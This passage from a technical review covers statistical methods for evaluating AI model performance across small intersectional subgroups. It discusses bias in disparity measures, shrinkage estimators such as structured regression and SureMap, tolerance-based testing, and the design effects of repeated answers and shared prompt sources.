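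*Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) evaluates a model that predicts which hospital patients will die. It divides patients into 30 groups by ethnicity, gender and insurance. The groups contain between 9 and 817 patients, with a median of five deaths per group. Sensitivity, the share of deaths that the model predicts, ranges from 33% to 100% across the groups, partly because some are so small. For a group with five deaths and a true sensitivity of 80%, the standard error is 18 percentage points. Evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into an "other" category, but then they can't find out whether the model fails the people in them.

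### Measures that exaggerate disparity

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of how much performance differs between groups, including the largest gap and the variance between groups. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups, all six overstated the true disparity on average, because random error spreads the groups' scores further apart, which inflates the measures.

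For the variance between $K$ groups, they derive the size of the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s score. In the 40-cell example the last term is $5.7^2$, or about 32 squared points. If the cells' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, the true variance is 16 and the observed variance averages 48. The evaluator would see a standard deviation of about 7 points.

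An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the last term and reporting zero if the result is negative. Without this correction, an evaluator who compares a breakdown into 40 languages with one into 15 age groups could wrongly conclude that the model's performance varies more across languages than across age groups, just because each language has fewer items.

Confidence intervals need a further correction if they come from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data. Resampling adds a second round of sampling error to the error already in the data, so the variance of a resampled pass rate is about $2p(1-p)/n$ instead of $p(1-p)/n$. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap estimate. They tested this with 5,000 people in 100 groups. When all groups had the same true accuracy, 95% intervals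 for the uncorrected and once-corrected variance never contained the true value of zero, while the doubly corrected intervals contained it over 99% of the time. When accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%, the intervals contained the true variance 10 to 15% of the time without a correction, 60 to 68% with one, and 93 to 95% with both.

The correction can change the conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on 1994 US census records to predict whether people earned more than \$50,000, and compared its true positive rate across racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity, but the doubly corrected ones included zero.

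The largest gap has no equally simple correction. An evaluator can simulate results in which every cell has the same accuracy and see how often the largest gap is at least as big as the observed one. In the 40-cell example, the largest gap would exceed about 31 points in 5% of simulations. An evaluator can also retest the worst-looking cells with new items. The new results don't have the bias that comes from picking the worst, so some cells will look much less unusual. The toolbox *meval* (2025) can help shortlist cells to retest. It ranks subgroups by both the size of the disparity and its p-value, and displays those with the best combined rank.

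### What an additive model buys

An evaluator can get more precise estimates by assuming that cells have something in common. The simplest assumption is that the attributes add up:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{baseline} + \text{sex effect} + \text{ethnicity effect} + \text{age effect}.$$

This model has nine parameters: the baseline, one difference between the sexes, four between ethnic groups and three between age bands. The estimate for older women of one ethnicity also uses the results for younger women, older men and everyone else. With equal numbers of items in each cell, the variance of each estimate falls to 9/40 of what it was, and the standard error falls from 5.7 to 2.7 points. An evaluator who estimated each cell separately would need about 8,900 items for the same precision.

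However, the additive model assumes there are no interactions, meaning problems specific to one combination of groups. Suppose the true accuracy is 60% for older women of one ethnicity and 80% for everyone else. On average, the model will estimate 75.5% for these women, which understates their 20-point shortfall by about three quarters. It will also estimate 76.5% for older men of the same ethnicity, whose true accuracy is 80%. For a single cell, the additive estimate has a lower expected squared error than the cell's own average only if the cell departs from the additive pattern by less than about 6.4 points.

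The evaluator can check the assumption by comparing each cell's own average with the model's estimate. In this example the difference would average 15.5 points, about three times its standard error, and would probably stand out. If the true accuracy were 70%, the difference would be about 1.6 times its standard error. Among 40 cells, chance alone usually produces at least one difference that is larger relative to its standard error.

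### Cells as a factorial design

Experimenters call this layout a factorial design. Each attribute is a factor, and the experiment includes every combination of the factors' levels. Its advantage is that every item helps estimate every main effect, the average difference between two levels of one factor. With 2,000 items at 80% accuracy, the gap between the sexes has a standard error of 1.8 points, even though the evaluator also splits the same items by ethnicity and age. Estimates of interactions are much less precise. The standard error is 5.7 points for the difference in the sex gap between two ethnic groups, and 16 points for the change in that difference from one age band to another.

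Splitting the test budget equally across cells is D-optimal for estimating all the main effects and interactions, as Ravichandran and colleagues showed for two-level factors. The result also holds for factors with four or five levels, because converting cell averages into effects only multiplies the determinant by a constant, which doesn't change the best split.

For the additive model, equal cells are also D-optimal if all outcomes are equally variable, but some very different designs are too. The model's precision depends only on how often each pair of levels from different attributes occurs together. An evaluator could leave 16 of the 40 cells empty, put 100 items in each of 16 others and 50 in each of the remaining eight, and get the same standard errors as with equal cells. This fractional factorial design is efficient if the additive model is true, but it provides no direct data on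 16 kinds of user. Equal cells also allow the evaluator to check for interactions, so they are better when items are available for every cell.

### Shrinkage

A compromise is to start from the model's prediction for a cell and move toward the cell's own average as far as the data justify. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme averages in. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use the formula

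$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{A}{A+\sigma_k^2}\,Z_k + \frac{\sigma_k^2}{A+\sigma_k^2}\,f_k.$$

Here $Z_k$ is the cell's own average, $\sigma_k$ its standard error, and $f_k$ the prediction from a regression on all cells. $A$ is the variance of the true accuracies around their predictions. The method estimates $A$ by taking the average squared difference between $Z_k$ and $f_k$ and subtracting the average $\sigma_k^2$, the same kind of correction that Lum and colleagues make. This is an empirical Bayes method because the data determine how much to shrink.

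Suppose the true accuracies vary around the additive predictions with a standard deviation of 4 points, so that $A$ is 16 squared points. With 50 items, $\sigma_k^2$ is 32 and the cell's own average gets a weight of one third, which rises to two thirds with 200 items. If the predictions were known exactly, the weighted estimate would have a typical error of 3.3 points with 50 items, compared with 5.7 for the cell's own average.

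Fogliato and colleagues tested the method on the accuracy of four small language models, with groups defined by topic or task. Across multiple-choice datasets, its mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the groups' own averages and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. In another test with groups of equal size, the median reduction relative to the groups' own averages was 19% with 10 items per group, 16% with 20 and 14% with 50. The regression alone reduced the error by 10% with 10 items but increased it by 52% with 50, because its bias doesn't shrink as the data grow.

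They also tried eight prediction tasks with groups defined by attributes such as race, age and sex. The method was at least as precise as both alternatives in six. In the other two, which had fewer than ten groups, the regression alone did better, probably because that is too few to estimate $A$ well.

### Shrinking toward main effects

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, let one regression decide how much of each effect to keep. It has an indicator for every attribute value and another for every cell, and can include other features of the data, such as the number of earlier hospital visits. The method chooses the coefficients $\theta$ to minimize

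$$\sum_k \frac{(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi_k - Z_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2} + \lambda\sum_j |\theta_j|,$$

where $\phi_k$ lists the features of cell $k$. The last term is a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. At $\lambda=0$ the estimates equal the cells' own averages, and at a very large $\lambda$ every cell gets the same estimate. Cross-validation, which checks predictions on data left out of the fit, picks a value in between. A cell keeps its own coefficient only if the attribute effects fit it poorly enough to be worth the penalty.

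Researchers drew test sets of 5,000 from the records of diabetes patients at 130 US hospitals and evaluated a model that predicts readmission. Combining race, age and gender produced 32 groups. Almost half had fewer than 25 patients, and one test set contained only six Hispanic women over 80. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than the groups' own averages on six performance measures, especially for the small groups. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still had close to the intended coverage. Valid intervals require a special bootstrap procedure, because structured regression deliberately biases its estimates, which makes the usual intervals too narrow.

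The same framework can test whether performance at an intersection differs from what the separate group effects predict. The evaluator fits the model with and without interactions and checks whether they improve the fit by more than chance would. Herlihy and colleagues did this for five speech-recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of Black and white men and women. When they treated every recording as independent, they found a significant interaction between race and gender. But the recordings came from only 105 people. After averaging the results for each speaker, they found clear evidence of separate race and gender effects but none of an interaction.

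SureMap, the method of Khodak and colleagues, assigns each kind of effect its own expected size. For cells defined by sex and age, it assumes

$$\mu_k = \theta_k + \tau_0\zeta + \tau_{\text{sex}}\,\zeta_{\text{sex}(k)} + \tau_{\text{age}}\,\zeta_{\text{age}(k)} + \tau_{\text{both}}\,\zeta_k.$$

Each $\zeta$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The draws are shared by cells with the same sex, cells with the same age or all cells, except for the last, which is specific to one cell. If $\tau_{\text{both}}$ is zero, the effects of sex and age add up, and if it is very large, each cell keeps its own average. The starting values $\theta_k$ are zero unless the evaluator has results from elsewhere.

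SureMap chooses the $\tau$ values without cross-validation by minimizing an unbiased estimate of the method's own error. Apart from a constant, the estimate is proportional to

$$\sum_k \frac{(\hat\mu_k - Z_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2} + 2\sum_k\frac{\partial\hat\mu_k}{\partial Z_k}.$$

The first sum grows as the estimates move away from the data, and the second grows as they fit the data's random error more closely.

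On the diabetes data and on a census task in which Llama 3 70B predicted people's incomes, SureMap was significantly more accurate than structured regression and the other methods tested. Its advantage was largest for small groups. On a speech-recognition task, it roughly matched the best alternative. Most of the benefit came from the overall average and the main effects. In a problem with three attributes, adding effects for pairs of attributes made the single-dataset version slightly worse.

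Results from other evaluations of the same AI model help even more. Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californian data and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories. Sharing results between them roughly halved the typical error compared with using each state's own group averages alone, and helped in all but two places. A developer whose customers each test the same model could do the same by collecting only their group averages and counts, not raw data.

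### Successors and trial methods

Survey statisticians have long used such methods, which they call small area estimation, for regions with few respondents. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) build on them in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* by first improving each group's own estimate with a cheap prediction of every item's score, then shrinking the improved estimates. On a benchmark and on human-graded traffic from a deployed agent, this was more accurate than leaving the group estimates unshrunk, and its intervals had close to the intended coverage.

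One version of Kawano and colleagues' method uses a hierarchy of categories, such as task types within benchmarks. That would suit dialects within languages, but SureMap's structure fits sex and age better because they cross each other. Kawano and colleagues also derive a cross-validation score that compares shrunken and unshrunken estimates on the same sample. Evaluators can use this score to choose a method, which Fogliato and colleagues had left as an open problem.

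Trial statisticians shrink estimated treatment effects the same way when they check whether a drug works consistently across 10 to 30 subgroups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) distinguishes models that handle one characteristic at a time, such as sex and then age, from models that include all characteristics together. It cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that shrinkage can predict effects more accurately than standard estimates. An evaluator can apply the formula above to each cell's change in accuracy to estimate which groups benefit from an AI model upgrade.

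Whether evaluators shrink their estimates at all probably matters more than which of these methods they use. Herlihy and colleagues found that structured regression and two classical shrinkage methods had similar accuracy, and Fogliato and colleagues found that their own method was about as efficient as structured regression.

### How planned shrinkage changes the split

If an evaluator plans to shrink the estimates, the prediction for a cell acts like extra data. Let $s_k$ be the standard deviation of one outcome in cell $k$, so that $\sigma_k^2 = s_k^2/n_k$. Treating the prediction as known, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

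$$\frac{A\,\sigma_k^2}{A+\sigma_k^2} = \frac{s_k^2}{n_k + s_k^2/A}.$$

The prediction is therefore worth $s_k^2/A$ items. At 80% accuracy and with $A$ equal to 16 squared points, that is 100 items per cell, twice as many as the evaluator actually tests. The split that minimizes a weighted sum of errors now has

$$n_k + \frac{s_k^2}{A} \propto \sqrt{w_k}\,s_k,$$

with no items for cells where this would make $n_k$ negative.

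With equal weights and equal variances, the best split under shrinkage is still an equal one. Shrinkage also doesn't change the rule that makes the least precise group as precise as possible. But it makes the split much more uneven when cells are weighted by their share of users. Suppose ten cells each contain 7% of users and the other 30 each contain 1%. Without shrinkage, the target-weighted rule assigns 94 items to each common cell and 35 to each rare one. With shrinkage, it assigns 181 and 6.

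That split minimizes the expected error for a randomly chosen user if the assumptions hold. But it provides almost no evidence about the rare cells, so the prediction carries 94% of the weight in their estimates. An evaluator looking for badly served groups should give each cell an equal share of the tests, or at least a substantial minimum, and use shrinkage only to analyze the results.

### How shrinkage can hide a badly served group

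Shrinkage reduces the average error over all cells but can increase the error for an unusual cell. Suppose a cell's predicted accuracy is 80% and its true accuracy is 50%. The table shows what the evaluator will report on average when $A$ is 16 squared points.

| Items in the cell | Weight of the cell's own results | Average reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 78% |
| 35 | 26% | 72% |
| 50 | 33% | 70% |
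| 200 | 67% | 60% |

Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased toward less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is. The estimates hide more of a group's problem when the group is smaller.

*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a paper on educational assessments, points out that standard small-area models have a related weakness because a single variance determines how strongly they pull every group toward the center. If 39 cells follow the additive pattern perfectly and one falls 20 points below it, the estimate of $A$ will be only about 10 squared points. Because the other cells fit so well, the unusual cell's own results get a weight of only about 24%, and an evaluator would on average report about 72% for a group whose true accuracy is 60%.

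Confidence intervals don't fully solve this. The intervals that Fogliato and colleagues use guarantee 95% coverage only on average across groups. With 40 cells, intervals that always contain the true value for 38 cells and never for the other two would meet that guarantee. Fogliato and colleagues caution against using these intervals to test individual groups, and against minimizing average error if only some groups matter. The evaluator should report each cell's own average and interval next to the shrunken estimate, and collect more items where the two disagree strongly.

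### Testing with a tolerance

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether performance differs between groups at all. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) defines a group's gap $\Delta_g$ as the distance between its performance and the weighted average of all groups. It proves that when groups are equally common and items are sampled at random, reliably detecting a largest gap of $\epsilon$ requires a number of items at least proportional to $G/\epsilon^2$, where $G$ is the number of groups. Each additional yes/no attribute doubles $G$ and therefore the minimum sample.

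They avoid this growth by testing a weaker claim. Conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance, is the average of the worst outcomes. Here it is the average gap among the worst-off groups whose combined weight is at most $1-\alpha$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\;\max_{Q:\,\sum_{g\in Q} w_g\le 1-\alpha}\;\sum_{g\in Q} w_g\Delta_g.$$

With 40 equally weighted cells, setting $\alpha=0.75$ gives the average of the ten largest gaps, and setting $\alpha=0.975$ gives the single largest gap.

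The test estimates the weighted variance between groups and reports a disparity if the estimate is at least $(1-\alpha)\epsilon^2/2$. This works because the variance is always at least $(1-\alpha)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha^2$. The test needs far fewer items per group than estimating each group's performance precisely would. Two items from a group with pass rate $p$ are enough for an unbiased estimate of $p^2$, because that is the chance that both pass. The errors in these estimates largely average out over many groups.

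If the evaluator samples each group $g$ in proportion to $w_g^{2/3}$, where $w_g$ is the group's weight, the required sample grows at most with the square root of the number of groups for a fixed gap and tolerance. This allocation is a compromise between proportional and equal allocation. The evaluator can instead choose groups at random according to their weights and test two items from each chosen group. The required sample then doesn't depend on the number of groups, but no group's weight may exceed a small constant times $\epsilon^4$, where $\epsilon$ is the gap. For a gap of 10 points, $\epsilon^4$ is 0.0001, so this method works only for evaluations with at least thousands of groups.

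Even the square-root result helps little with 40 cells. The full bound has a second term, proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, that dominates when gaps are small. Ignoring constants and the tolerance, the bound is lower than the requirement for the largest gap only when $\epsilon > G^{-1/3}$. For a 10-point gap, this requires more than 1,000 groups. The method is designed for audits that combine many attributes, where even two items per group may be too many.

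With conditional value-at-risk, however, a small group can fail badly without affecting the result much. Suppose a model is 40% accurate in one of 40 equally weighted cells and 80% accurate in the rest. The largest gap from the average is 39 points, but the conditional value-at-risk at $\alpha=0.75$ is only 4.8 points, because it averages that gap with nine gaps of 1 point. A test for a value of 10 points isn't designed to catch this. Giving that cell a weight of 25% would raise the value to 30 points, but the evaluator would have to suspect the cell before the test.

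## Choosing prompts, sources and repeated answers

The formulas for splitting a test budget assume that observations are independent, but they often aren't. An evaluator may ask the same question ten times, give a model the same request in two dialects, or take fifty questions from a single document. Related observations tend to succeed or fail together, so they usually provide less information about a group's average than the same number of independent ones. One example is the speech-recognition data that Herlihy and colleagues analyzed, which include many recordings per speaker.

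For a gap between groups, though, shared prompts can be an advantage, because difficulty that affects both groups equally cancels.

### Separate and shared prompts

One way to keep track of this is to write each score as a sum of four parts:

$$y = \mu_g + b_p + c_{gp} + e.$$

Here $\mu_g$ is the average score for group $g$. The prompt effect $b_p$ is how much easier or harder prompt $p$ is than the average prompt, whichever group it represents. The group-by-prompt effect $c_{gp}$ is the extra ease or difficulty of that prompt for group $g$, for example because a word in it means something else in the group's dialect. The answer noise $e$ is the variation between answers when the model gets the same prompt again. The last three parts have variances $\sigma_b^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, which statisticians call variance components because they add up to the variance of a single score.

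Say each group gets $n$ prompts and the model answers each one $k$ times. The prompt effects average out over $n$ prompts, while the answer noise averages out over all $nk$ answers. If the groups have separate prompts, the variance of the gap is

$$\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}\right).$$

In a crossed design, both groups get the same base prompts. The effect $b_p$ is then part of both averages and cancels, which leaves

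$$\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}\right).$$

At a pass rate of 60%, a pass/fail score has a variance of 0.24, which might consist of 0.10 from prompts, 0.02 from the group-by-prompt effect and 0.12 from answer noise. With 100 prompts per group and one answer to each prompt, the standard error of the gap is then 6.9 points if the groups get separate prompts and 5.3 if they share the same ones. With ten answers to each prompt, these standard errors fall to 5.1 and 2.5 points, respectively.

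Repeated answers help the shared design more because answer noise makes up most of the error that remains after the prompt effect cancels. But however many answers the evaluator collects per prompt, the standard error can't fall below 4.9 points with separate prompts or 2.0 with shared ones. The group-by-prompt effect stays the same each time a prompt is repeated, so only more prompts can average it out.

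The components also determine $r$, the correlation between two versions of a request, which sets how much pairing helps in the earlier formulas. With one answer per version, $r$ is 0.10/0.24, or 0.42. Averaging ten answers per version raises it to 0.76.

Every group gets the same number of prompts in a crossed design, but the evaluator can vary the number of repeats by group. If answers are noisier for one of two groups, the best ratio of repeats is the ratio of the groups' noise standard deviations, by the same argument as for Neyman allocation.

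### More prompts or more answers

The table shows the standard error of the gap for several ways to spend 2,000 answers, with the same components as before.

| Prompts per group | Answers per prompt | Separate prompts (points) | Shared prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 5 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.1 | 2.5 |

If new prompts are free, the evaluator should ask each one once. Otherwise the best number of repeats depends on relative costs. Let $C_p$ be the cost of preparing one group's version of a prompt and $C_a$ the cost of generating and scoring one answer. For shared prompts, the variance at a fixed budget is lowest at

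$$k = \sqrt{\frac{C_p}{C_a}\cdot\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_c^2}}.$$

For separate prompts, $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2$ replaces $\sigma_c^2$. If a prompt costs ten times as much as an answer, the best number in the example is about eight answers per shared prompt but only three per separate prompt. When people must score every answer, or each answer is a long agent run, $C_a$ is high and one answer per prompt is often best.

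Experiments confirm that repeated answers have limited value for estimating a benchmark average. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) generated 50 answers to every prompt in four benchmarks with four open-weight models from 2024. On MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning problems, the standard error for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 1.65 points with one deterministic answer per prompt to 1.00 with 50 answers. On the much larger MMLU-Pro, the standard error for Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 0.44 to 0.40. Using 50 times as many prompts would have reduced the standard error by a factor of about seven.

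Evaluators sometimes set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero to avoid answer noise. This mostly hides the noise, because the model gives one fixed answer where it could easily have given another. An accident of wording then becomes part of the group-by-prompt effect, and repeats can't average it out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this kind of trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning. Answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and differences between questions dominated at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same. A deterministic score can also misstate a model's average performance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on MuSR with deterministic answers and 29.0% over 50 random ones.

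The evaluator also has to decide whether the prompts are a sample from a wider population or the only prompts of interest. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of items. For a fixed set of 100 shared prompts, only answer noise counts, and ten answers to each would give a standard error of 1.5 points instead of 2.5. The smaller figure is rarely right for a gap between groups of users, because users will send other prompts.

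This choice can change a conclusion. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalyzed the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, whose published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also included the variation between tasks and between the software harnesses that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

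### How large the components are in practice

Wang measured answer noise and differences between questions for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In most of the benchmarks, the chance of a correct answer roughly followed a beta distribution across questions, with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's overall accuracy. Under this distribution, the average answer noise is $p(1-p)/2$, half of the total variance. Half is a reasonable default for an evaluator with no repeated answers, and the example above uses it.

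Wang also found that when two models answer the same questions, answer noise usually contributes more to the standard error than the questions do. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half that from answer noise. In the example above, the ratio is 0.41. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about 1/6.

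Sharing questions and averaging answers can together greatly reduce the standard error. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, Wang gives a standard error of 6 points for a typical difference between two models tested on separate questions with one answer per question. Sharing the questions reduces it to 4 points, and averaging many answers as well reduces it to 1 or 2. These figures are for comparisons between models, and the group-by-prompt effect for two dialect versions of a request might be larger or smaller than the model-by-question effect for two models. The evaluator therefore needs repeated answers from a pilot to estimate the group-by-prompt effect.

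For each shared prompt, the evaluator averages the $k$ answers to each version and subtracts one average from the other. If $V_D$ is the variance of these differences across prompts, an estimate of the group-by-prompt variance is

$$\hat\sigma_c^2 = \frac{V_D}{2} - \frac{\hat\sigma_e^2}{k}.$$

The noise $\hat\sigma_e^2$ is estimated from the spread of repeated answers to the same version, so each version needs at least two answers. With the components above and five answers, $V_D/2$ averages 0.044, more than twice the true value of 0.02. Adding prompts doesn't fix this error. In a test by Wang with five answers per question, the estimate without the correction still had a relative error of about 70% with 2,000 questions. The evaluator needs this calculation only to choose between more prompts and more repeats. The standard error of the finished result, $\sqrt{V_D/n}$, already includes both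 sources of variation.

Messing extends the same approach to the wording of instructions, the temperature and the judge (a language model that scores the answers). Each component of the variance shrinks as the evaluator averages over more questions, wordings or judges. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, while all the terms for wording together made up 2.7%. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as first using all available questions and then adding new wordings.

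On 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, the judges were the largest source of variance. Differences in their overall harshness made up 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular responses made up another 16.7%. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error. A full design with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would require 120 times as many judgments as the original and reduce the standard error only slightly further.

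If the same judges score both groups, the gap between groups is less sensitive to harsh judges than an average score is. A judge who takes five points off everyone lowers both averages equally, so the gap doesn't change. But if a judge marks down answers to one dialect, this adds a group-by-judge effect that more prompts won't average out. If this effect has a standard deviation of 3 points for each group, a single judge adds an error of 4.2 points to the gap, and averaging over three judges reduces this to 2.4.

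The wording of the instructions can have the same effect. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports tests of bias benchmarks with 22 versions of the prompt and five runs of each. The choice of version explained most of the variance in the fairness scores and could reverse the direction of a bias. This is compatible with the 2.7% for MMLU, because the analysis compared wording only with run-to-run noise. Messing's figures also include the differences between questions, which are much larger. An evaluator who uses one set of instructions for a thousand prompts has still tested only one wording, so it is safer to spread the prompts over several wordings.

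*Position* (2026) describes an audit that crosses four user descriptions (two genders by two religions) with four occupations and four families of wording. A companion run repeats a fixed set of prompts with five random seeds to separate differences between prompts from random variation in the answers. The model tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, appeared fair or unfair depending on which of several plausible protocols the evaluator chose.

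The variance components also depend on what the evaluator measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 answers to each. For originality, prompts accounted for 36.4% of the variance and repeated answers to the same prompt for 10.6%. For the number of ideas, prompts accounted for 4.2% and repeated answers for 33.7%. The right number of repeats for one measure may therefore be too many for another.

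### When prompts share a source

Different prompts can also be related. A source is whatever several prompts have in common, such as a template, a document or the user who wrote them. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between sources. With $m$ prompts from each source and $n$ prompts in total, there are $n/m$ sources, so the average score has variance

$$\frac{\rho s^2}{n/m} + \frac{(1-\rho)s^2}{n} = \frac{s^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

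The factor in brackets is the design effect. It is 1 if every prompt has its own source and $m$ if prompts from the same source always get the same score. The number of prompts divided by the design effect is the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate.

The study by Seshadri and colleagues included 88 conversations with older speakers of African American Vernacular English, four per person. If 20% of the variance lay between people, the design effect would be 1.6, and the 88 conversations would give only as much information as 55 independent ones. The standard error of the group's success rate would then be 6.4 points instead of 5.0.

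*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether this formula predicts the precision of real evaluations. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school math problems in which each template produces many variants. Qiu used a small math model to generate 64 answers to each problem, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems with 16 answers each. The sets had the same mix of difficulty but came from different numbers of templates.

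| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | How often an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

Every row has the same number of problems and the same ordinary interval width, about 13.5 points. With ten templates, that interval is wrong about half the time. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so a second variant of a template adds little information. At that correlation, going from five to ten problems per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

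The correlation is this high partly because Qiu averaged 16 answers, which reduces answer noise and leaves a larger share of the remaining variance between templates. An evaluator who plans to ask each prompt once should estimate $\rho$ from single answers.

SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 code repositories, shows less clustering. Qiu used the published results of 129 AI systems to simulate evaluations with 40 tasks. The correlation $\rho$ was only about 0.037, but even a small correlation matters when each source supplies many tasks. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 random tasks and 9.0 for 20 tasks from each of two repositories, so the concentrated set was about as precise as 26 random tasks.

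The simple design effect did not predict these changes exactly. For ten templates, it predicts a standard deviation 2.77 times that of the 100-template design, but Qiu measured a ratio of 3.52 on held-out questions. The 100-template design used a large share of the available templates, which left less to chance. Drawing $t$ of $T$ available sources multiplies the between-source variance by $1-t/T$, and with this correction the predicted ratio was 3.49. The correction is right only if the evaluator does not want to generalize beyond the available sources to other documents or users.

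Estimating $\rho$ from the evaluation itself doesn't work well with few sources. One standard method, resampling whole sources from the results, gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, with $\rho$ from other data, raised these rates to at least 93% in all the concentrated designs. On SWE-bench Verified, the results of three earlier systems were enough to plan a typical new evaluation. For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 original questions, because smaller pilots were much less reliable.

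The pilot should not share sources with the main test. Several GSM-Symbolic templates come from the same original question, and Qiu's first analysis accidentally had related templates in both parts. This barely affected the results for average accuracy, but it made the intervals for a more complicated score look better than they were.

Evaluators can also mistake an uneven mix of topics for clustering. Qiu drew problems from only 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty in MATH-500, which gave an apparent $\rho$ of 0.40. Once every draw had the same mix, the ordinary intervals worked. Evaluators should therefore fix the mix of topics and difficulty in each group before estimating $\rho$. Even then, the estimate may not transfer to another model, since $\rho$ ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 across the SWE-bench systems.

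A crossed design reduces the problem of shared sources, because any difficulty a template adds for both groups cancels when their scores are subtracted. The relevant $\rho$ is then the correlation between these differences for prompts from the same source. It is often smaller than the correlation between the scores, but it can still be large if a template contains an expression that the model misreads in one dialect.

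A prompt can belong to several sources at once. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports on an audit of hiring, lending and emergency care decisions in which models were given profiles of people under names that signal race. Each condition had 150 sets of profiles per field, but only 12 base profiles. The paper's analysis includes separate effects for the base profile, the pair of names and the set. If an evaluator used only one name per race, the effects of those particular names would remain in the measured gap however many profiles were tested.

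### How many prompts to take from each source

If sources cost nothing, the evaluator should take one prompt from each. In practice it takes work to recruit a participant, license a document or write a template, and further prompts from the same source are cheaper. Let $C_s$ be the cost of a source and $C_p$ the cost of a prompt from it. With $J$ sources, the evaluator pays $J(C_s + mC_p)$ and gets a variance of

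$$\frac{s^2}{J}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

The product of cost and variance doesn't depend on $J$, and it is smallest at

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C_s}{C_p}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

The table gives this number for three values of $\rho$. The lowest value is close to the $\rho$ of the SWE-bench repositories, and the highest is the $\rho$ of the GSM-Symbolic templates.

| Cost of a source relative to a prompt | $\rho = 0.04$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.74$ |
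|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| 50 | 35 | 14 | 4 |

If recruiting a participant costs four times as much as one task and $\rho$ is 0.2, the best number is four tasks per person, which is what Seshadri and colleagues used. A rough guess is good enough, because using two or eight tasks per person would raise the variance by only about 13% for the same money.

### Correcting the split

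Clustering changes the best split between groups if it is stronger in one of them. With separate prompts and design effects $D_1$ and $D_2$, the variance of the gap is

$$\frac{s_1^2 D_1}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2 D_2}{n_2}.$$

This is the earlier formula with $s_k\sqrt{D_k}$ in place of $s_k$, so the best split is

$$n_k \propto s_k\sqrt{D_k}.$$

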